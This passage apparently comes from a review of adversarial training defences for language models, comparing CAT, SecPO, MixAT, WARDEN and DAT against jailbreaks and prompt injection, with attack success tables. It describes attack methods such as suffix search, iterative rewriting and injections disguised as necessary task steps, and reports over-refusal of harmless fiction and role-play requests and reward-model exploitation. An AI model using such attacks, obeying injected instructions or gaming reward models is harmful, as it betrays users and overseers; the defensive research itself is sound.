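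The results for ER-CAT are mixed, although Fu and Wang conclude that it gives a better balance between robustness and usefulness. Across six models and six attacks, ER-CAT lowered the attack success rate in 18 of 36 cases, raised it in 13 and left it unchanged in 5. It made Vicuna and Mistral more useful than CAT did (65% against 37%, and 29% against 16%) but generally easier to attack. On Llama 2, it reduced the success rate of every attack, and usefulness fell by less than two points. On Llama 3.1, usefulness fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, with no consistent gain in robustness.

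It is also unclear how much the penalty contributed. Fu and Wang set the safety weight $\alpha$ to 0.5 for CAT but 0.1 for ER-CAT. A lower safety weight could by itself make a model more useful and less robust, which is what happened on Vicuna and Mistral. When they varied $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1, the results did not change consistently. A run with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and no penalty would help separate the two effects.

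### Counter-evidence from prompt injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that continuous training did not help against prompt injection. It started from Meta-SecAlign, an existing defence that uses DPO. Meta-SecAlign plants a simple injected instruction in the text that accompanies a user's request, then trains the model to prefer an answer to the user over an answer to the injection.

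In the continuous version, Chen and colleagues added ten trainable vectors to each injection and adjusted them for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to obey. They tried three positions for the vectors. They then tested the resulting Llama 3.1 8B models with six fixed types of injection on 9,160 texts, and checked general ability with exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

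| Training | Successful injections | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Plain text | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random positions, 5 steps | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random positions, 10 steps | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences, 5 steps | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences, 10 steps | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection, 5 steps | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
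| End of injection, 10 steps | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

All six continuous versions let through more injections than plain text training, which needs no search. Ten steps protected the model better than five at each position, but reduced its general ability.

This result does not directly contradict the jailbreak experiments. Chen and colleagues inserted new vectors, while CAT shifts the embeddings of existing tokens within a norm bound. CAT also trains models to give one fixed refusal, but a model under prompt injection has to complete a different task each time, and strongly perturbed inputs may interfere with learning to do this.

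The test also favours plain text training, because its fixed injections resemble the ones used in that training. Attackers who adapted their injections to the model had success rates of 84.6% to 95.1% against plain text training. Adaptive attacks would be a fairer test of what a stronger training adversary adds, but Chen and colleagues do not report how the continuous versions did against them.

### How SecPO trains

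Chen and colleagues instead trained on real text, using a language model to search for strong injections. Their method, Secure Preference Optimization (SecPO), changes both the examples and the loss.

For each training text, the search works as follows:

1. An attacker model proposes eight versions of the injected instruction.
2. The current version of the model in training answers a request containing each one.
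3. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far each answer follows the injection and suggests improvements.
4. The attacker model uses this feedback to write eight new versions.

After 30 rounds, the model trains on the best of the 240 injections generated for each text. This search is a form of PAIR, so SecPO trains on prompt-level attacks instead of attacks found by token search. With 19,157 training texts, the search evaluates about 4.6 million injections. Running many queries in parallel kept the training time for Llama 3.1 8B to 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs.

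The new loss corrects a problem with using DPO for security. DPO keeps the model close to its original version on the same input. When that input contains an injection, the original model tends to obey it, so DPO holds the model close to the behaviour it is supposed to unlearn. An ideal model would respond to the injected text exactly as the original responds to the clean text. SecPO therefore shows the original model the clean text:

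$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^+\mid x_{\text{clean}})}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{p_0(y^-\mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is the response that answers the user, $y^-$ is the response that follows the injection, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. In ordinary DPO, $x_{\text{inj}}$ would appear in all four places. CAPO had already given the original model the clean request in 2024, but did so to keep training stable.

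The change gives more weight to training examples where the injection strongly affects the original model. Suppose the original model favours the correct answer by 1,000 to 1 on the clean text, but favours the injected task by 100 to 1 once the injection is added. Partway through training, the new model favours the correct answer by 100 to 1 on the injected text. With Chen and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.1, this example has a weight of 0.28 in the next update under DPO and 0.56 under SecPO. The DPO weight is lower because DPO compares the new model with the original on the injected text, where the new model is already much better, while SecPO compares it with the original's stronger preference on the clean text.

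Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6 27B on the injections they had found for Llama, without a new search. They attacked both models with three methods that they had not used in training. The genetic attack and TAP, a branching search, could try up to 800 injections per text. PISmith trains its own attacker model and had ten attempts. The table shows attack success rates:

| Model and attack | Simple injections, DPO | Searched injections, DPO | Searched injections, SecPO |
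|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Both changes helped in every case without reducing usefulness. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 46.9% before training to 47.5% after, and Qwen's average rose from 88.9% to 89.1%.

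The Qwen results also show that adversarial examples can help a model they were not made for. With DPO, the reused injections protected Qwen much less against the genetic attack and TAP than the fresh ones protected Llama. With SecPO's loss, the two models did about equally well. Reusing the examples also cut training time to seven hours on eight processors, so developers who can't run the search themselves can still benefit from it.

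SecPO also protected AI agents, although its training texts contained no agent tasks. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, the genetic attack succeeded against Qwen 78.8% of the time after Meta-SecAlign training and 8.8% after SecPO. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. Chen and colleagues examined injections that still succeeded and found that they often presented the attacker's instruction as a necessary step in the user's task.

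SecPO also requires the system to label which text comes from the user and which from an untrusted source. It doesn't address jailbreaks, where the harmful request comes from the user.

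## Whether protection of generative models extends to other attacks

R2D2 and CAT make models much better at resisting suffix attacks, but an attacker can also rewrite the whole request in fluent language. Tests by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, show that CAT protects much less against rewriting than against suffix attacks, although Fu and Wang describe it as a defence against both.

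They tried to obtain harmful answers to 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates for a suffix attack (GCG), for persuasive rewrites, and for iterative rewriting (PAIR). "Rewrites only" means training on persuasive rewrites without perturbing any embeddings:

| Model | Training | Suffix | Persuasive rewrites | Iterative rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 97.5% |
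| | R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 7.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 40.0% | 42.5% |
| | Rewrites only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 47.5% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| | CAT | 7.5% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| | Rewrites only | 52.5% | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 70.0% | 57.5% | 82.5% |
| | CAT | 5.0% | 30.0% | 72.5% |
| | Rewrites only | 67.5% | 10.0% | 50.0% |

CAT nearly stopped the suffix attack on all three models. It also helped Zephyr against iterative rewriting, but made little or no difference for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 were trained on rewrites alone, the suffix attack worked about as well on them as it did without a defence.

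R2D2's 7.5% attack success rate under iterative rewriting, an apparent exception, did not carry over to a different collection of requests. When Dékány and colleagues used 40 harmful requests from XSTest, iterative rewriting succeeded against R2D2 87.5% of the time. R2D2 may have learned to recognise the phrasing of HarmBench requests, which would also explain why it refused harmless requests in the same style.

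Individual figures in the table are uncertain. Three runs of iterative rewriting against the same CAT version of Zephyr had success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%.

### Counting a request as broken if any attack succeeds

Separate success rates can understate the risk, because an attacker is free to try several methods. Dékány and colleagues therefore report an "at least one" attack success rate, which counts a request as broken if any attack in a set obtains a harmful answer. For $n$ requests, it is

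$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a s_{i,a}$$

where $s_{i,a}$ is 1 if attack $a$ succeeds on request $i$ and 0 if it fails. Here is an invented example with ten requests and three attacks:

| Attack | Requests it breaks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | 1, 2 | 20% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 2, 3, 4 | 30% |
| Iterative rewriting | 4, 5, 6 | 30% |
| Any of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 60% |

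The three rates average about 27%, less than half the any-attack rate. The any-attack rate must be between 30%, the highest single rate, and 80%, the sum of all three. It would be 30% if the other two attacks worked only on requests where the most successful attack also worked.

Real attacks also succeed on different requests. Against Zephyr trained with CAT, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. This combined rate cannot fall as testers add attacks or attempts, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts.

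### MixAT: perturbing the embeddings of rewritten requests

CAT and training on rewrites have complementary weaknesses, so Dékány and colleagues combined them. Their method, MixAT, first rewrites a harmful request and then searches for the worst embedding perturbation around the rewritten version. The search covers

$$\{E(x')+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of persuasive rewrites of request $x$, $E$ gives the token embeddings, and $\epsilon$ is the norm bound. By default, half the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, so that the model also learns to refuse plain requests. The rewrites draw on 40 persuasion strategies and cost less than a dollar per training run.

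The table gives the any-attack rate for the plain request and six attacks. "Harmless answered" is the share of XSTest's 250 harmless requests that the model did not refuse. These requests test for excessive refusal. MT-Bench measures the quality of answers in conversation, as judged by GPT-4o:

| Model | Training | Any attack | Harmless answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | None | 100% | 98.8% | 61.4 |
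| | CAT | 70.0% | 50.8% | 55.5 |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 54.3 |
| | MixAT with suffixes | 7.5% | 56.4% | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 90.0% | 98.0% | 73.3 |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | 65.7 |
| | Latent | 40.0% | 63.6% | 67.3 |
| | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | 55.6 |
| | MixAT with suffixes | 15.0% | 47.6% | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 100% | 99.2% | 85.3 |
| | CAT | 92.5% | 52.4% | 71.8 |
| | MixAT | 15.0% | 40.4% | 62.3 |
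| | MixAT with suffixes | 5.0% | 46.8% | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | None | 100% | 98.8% | 85.4 |
| | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | 72.4 |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | 70.3 |

MixAT's lead over CAT is far too large to be chance, even with 40 requests. It also held in a test on 240 requests that left out the slow suffix attack. In that test, at least one attack succeeded on 6.7% of requests against Zephyr trained with MixAT, compared with 56.2% for CAT. Much of this protection was against methods that MixAT had not trained on. Iterative rewriting succeeded on at most 7.5% of requests against any of the four MixAT models.

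MixAT's main weakness was suffixes, which succeeded on 22.5% of requests against Llama 3. "MixAT with suffixes" also added suffixes found by token search to a tenth of the training examples. This lowered the any-attack rate further but lengthened Zephyr's training on one processor from about two hours to 16.

Dékány and colleagues conclude that MixAT gives the best balance of robustness and usefulness, but the usefulness scores only partly support this. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by about two points at most, but three of the four models trained with MixAT refused more than half of XSTest's harmless requests. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B also scored about ten points lower on MT-Bench with MixAT than with CAT.

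How often a model refuses harmless requests may depend on chance and on settings that developers could improve. Zephyr models from three MixAT training runs answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the harmless requests. A model trained with a version of MixAT that perturbed only rewritten requests answered 93.6% and had an any-attack rate of 12.5%, but Dékány and colleagues report only one run of that version.

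Two other experiments help explain why MixAT works. The first compared it with DualAT, which alternates between unperturbed rewrites and perturbed original requests. MixAT had a lower any-attack rate in eight of nine comparisons with different shares of rewrites, so perturbing the rewrites seems to help. In the second, Dékány and colleagues generated all the adversarial examples in advance on the original model. As with classifiers, this gave weaker protection, and the any-attack rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3.

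### WARDEN: more weight for harder examples

Most adversarial training averages the loss over all examples in a batch, so a few very successful attacks may have little influence. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give harder examples more weight. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to CAT, CAPO or MixAT without changing how these search for perturbations. It replaces the average of the losses $L_1,\dots,L_B$ in a batch with

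$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)\right\}$$

The gradient of this expression gives example $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}$$

A small $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on the highest losses, and a large one brings the weights close to equal. Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the weights may move from equality, rather than bounding a norm. The limit applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The small constant $\kappa$ keeps the calculation stable.

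Suppose three examples have losses of 0, 1 and 2. An ordinary average gives each a third of the weight. With $\lambda+\kappa=1$, the weights would be 9%, 24% and 67%, which is further from equal weighting than $\epsilon=0.1$ allows. The best $\lambda$ for that limit gives weights of 17%, 30% and 53%.

WARDEN either learns $\lambda$ along with the model or recalculates the best value for every batch. The table shows the average success rate over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, an automated prompt-level attack. The figures in brackets are the share of 40 simple harmless questions that the model answered:

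| Model | Base method | No reweighting | Learned $\lambda$ | Recalculated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% (90%) | 3.9% (100%) | 6.3% (97.5%) |
| | CAPO | 22.6% (97.5%) | 19.8% (55%) | 12.1% (47.5%) |
| | MixAT | 1.3% (97.5%) | 0.0% (100%) | – |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 10.0% (100%) | 5.6% (95%) | 5.8% (95%) |
| | CAPO | 44.1% (97.5%) | 38.6% (95%) | 20.6% (95%) |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 10.6% (97.5%) | 7.8% (97.5%) | 6.5% (97.5%) |
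| | CAPO | 0.0% (85%) | 0.3% (97.5%) | 0.1% (97.5%) |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% (100%) | 0.0% (65%) | 4.5% (100%) |
| | MixAT | 3.1% (90%) | 1.3% (100%) | – |

The best result is for CAPO on Mistral, where recalculating $\lambda$ more than halved the average success rate and barely increased refusals. The model still gave harmful answers to 32.5% of plain requests, so its any-attack rate is at least that high. On Zephyr, CAPO with WARDEN refused about half of the harmless questions.

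The gains over CAT and MixAT are smaller and less certain. The CAT figures come from models that Zhang and colleagues retrained. On Llama 3, the version that CAT's developers released had an average attack success rate of 1.25%, lower than the 4.5% for WARDEN with a recalculated $\lambda$, though it answered only 85% of the harmless questions. The improvements over MixAT amount to very few requests out of 40.

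The reweighting also needs careful tuning. For CAPO on Mistral, a fixed $\lambda$ of 5 gave an average success rate of 53.6%, worse than no reweighting. Robustness was best with $\epsilon$ around 0.1 and declined at larger values, perhaps because a few examples then dominated training.

WARDEN's results provide little evidence of how well it resists fluent rewriting, because the tests left out persuasive and iterative rewriting, the attacks that worked best against CAT in Dékány and colleagues' study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to known examples doesn't guarantee protection against very different attacks.

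### Covering more ways to make a request

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training with a fixed set of requests has two sources of error. The search may miss the worst perturbation of a training request, and the training requests may leave out many ordinary ways of asking for the same thing. CAT addresses only the first error, because every perturbation starts from one of the training requests. A model can therefore refuse an optimised attack yet comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it.

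Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model to produce more varied requests. Most chatbots write text from left to right, but a diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere. They give it the beginning of a harmful answer, and it fills in a request that could have led to that answer. They sample 1,000 requests for each harmful behaviour, test them on the model they want to protect, and keep the 16 that produce the most harmful answers, for a total of 1,600 training requests.

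DAT then applies a version of CAT to these requests:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y^-\sim D_h,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y^-)}\left[\max_\delta\; \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)}{p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta)}\right]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

Here $y^-$ is the harmful answer, $y^+$ is the refusal and $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those it gave before training. The search has no effective norm bound, so only the number of steps limits the perturbation.

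Hu and colleagues prove that the average loss over diffusion-written requests differs from the average over real ones by at most $2M\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the largest possible size of the loss and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the diffusion model's requests are from real ones on average. The proof supports the general idea but doesn't describe the actual training, because keeping only the 16 most effective requests changes the distribution, and the loss has no upper limit unless the developer imposes one.

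The tests used 100 harmful requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. "Noisy text" means scrambled words, random capitals and altered characters. The any-attack rate also covers repeated attempts with the plain request:

| Model | Training | Suffix | Iterative rewriting | Noisy text | Diffusion-written requests | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
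| | CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| | MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| | Diffusion-written requests only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | None | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| | CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% |
| | MixAT with suffixes | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% |

DAT's any-attack rate is less than half of MixAT's on both models. However, its entire advantage comes from the diffusion-written requests, which use the same sampling method as its training data. Based on the single-attack rates, the any-attack rate without these requests would be between 4% and 10% for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT on Llama 3. On Qwen2.5, it would be between 5% and 8% for both.

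The results still show a serious weakness in MixAT, because the diffusion-written prompts were fluent text and succeeded on three-quarters of the test requests. They also show that DAT's protection carries over to new harmful topics, but they don't establish that it carries over to new ways of asking. Hu and colleagues did not test past-tense or translated requests, although these motivated their method.

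*Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports tests in which earlier forms of latent adversarial training greatly reduced the success of attacks in other languages but only modestly reduced the success of requests disguised as code. Translation may therefore be a smaller problem for these models than Hu and colleagues suggest.

Both parts of DAT, the diffusion-written requests and the embedding perturbations, mattered. Training only on the requests gave Llama 3 almost no protection against noisy text, while adding the perturbations stopped that attack completely. More effective requests also gave better protection. At similar refusal rates, training on the 16 most effective requests per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on one highly effective request per behaviour stopped 46%.

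Undefended Llama 3 answered 66% of harmless XSTest requests. After DAT it answered 46%, the same share as after CAT. Dékány and colleagues found that the undefended model answered 98%, so the two studies evidently scored the test differently.

### Judges, budgets and what the attacker knew

Differences between the studies make their success rates hard to compare:

| | Dékány and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
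|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 40, HarmBench | 40, HarmBench | 100, JailbreakBench |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | Not named | StrongREJECT, score above 0.5 |
| Suffix search | 500 steps | Not given | Not given |
| Iterative rewriting | 20 parallel attempts of 3 steps | Not tested | 1 attempt of 20 steps |
| Other budgets | 10 persuasive rewrites | Not given | 1,000 noisy versions, 1,000 answers to the plain request, 1,024 diffusion-written requests |

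These choices can greatly change the results. With CAT on Llama 3, iterative rewriting succeeded 70% of the time in Dékány and colleagues' study and 13% in Hu and colleagues'. Even without a defence, the attack succeeded less often in the second study, at 30% compared with 67.5% in the first. The studies differed in the number of attempts, attacker models, judges and requests, and Hu and colleagues had modified CAT.

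The suffix attack uses the defended model's gradients, so it assumes the attacker has full access to the model, while iterative rewriting needs only the model's answers. The human-written jailbreaks and the diffusion-written requests do not adapt to the defence. None of the three studies tailored an attack to how a particular defence works. Dékány and colleagues expect that attackers who invent new strategies could get past adversarial training.

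### Text scoring models: a test without a judge

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* avoids having to judge whether answers are harmful by studying models that only rank texts. An edit attack succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to the top of the search results or gives a rejected chatbot answer a higher score than the preferred one. The experiments used a small BERT retriever, a reranker based on Qwen3 0.6B and a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B.

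Training on edits and inserted sentences adds a penalty when the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$w\,\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets the strength of the training. The experiment trained each model at several strengths and measured whether stronger training went with greater robustness. The table shows rank correlations, with signs arranged so that 1 means robustness always rose with strength and negative values mean it tended to fall. No training method used word swaps proposed by a language model, so those rows are the fairest test of transfer:

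| Attack | Model | Simple edits | HotFlip edits | PGD on embeddings | Inserted text | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed word swaps | Retriever | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| | Reranker | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| | Reward model | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Inserted sentences | Retriever | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| | Reranker | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
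| | Reward model | 0.17 | 0.28 | −0.07 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Training on either kind of edit helped all three models resist the new word swaps. PGD training helped less consistently, and training on paraphrases hardly helped. Only training on inserted text reliably protected against inserted sentences.

The effect can be small even when the correlation is high. PGD has a correlation of 0.58 for inserted sentences on the retriever, but at medium strength it lowered the attack's success rate only from 31.2% to 28.2%. Training on inserted text lowered it to 10.2%.

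Each edit attack could take up to 512 steps. HotFlip also had access to the model's parameters, while the others needed only its scores. As in the jailbreak studies, no attack targeted a particular defence.

Larger models were not consistently safer. Among three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and no known adversarial training, attacks that inserted sentences succeeded more often as model size increased, although the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to attack.

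### Attackers that learn

Reward models also face an adaptive attacker in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, and it may find answers that score well without being good. The text-scoring paper trained Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary reward model and with one trained on simple edits, HotFlip edits, PGD and inserted text.

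Gemini 3 Flash then compared the two chat models' answers to 1,774 prompts. It chose the answer from the model trained with the medium-strength robust reward model in about 46% of comparisons and the other model's answer in 40% to 43%, depending on the settings. This small but statistically significant advantage suggests that the protection extended to an attacker whose methods nobody had specified in advance.

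A search for attacks that doesn't improve along with the model may run out of useful examples. In SecPO's training, Chen and colleagues rarely found effective prompt injections after step 30. Developers can also train the attacker, as in *GPT-Red* (2026), where an attacker and a defender model train against each other. OpenAI used progressively stronger versions of this attacker to train each production model from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6. The paper reports high robustness for GPT-5.6 on a wide range of tests but says robustness "remains far from solved".

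*CHASE* (2026) reports that training against a learned attacker's fluent rewrites protected a model against other jailbreaks too. The attacker had no templates and discovered effective ways of framing a request by itself. The defended model also refused many harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, because jailbreaks most often use these settings. *CHASE* treats these refusals as a necessary drawback of the protection, but they would make the model less useful to someone writing a crime novel.
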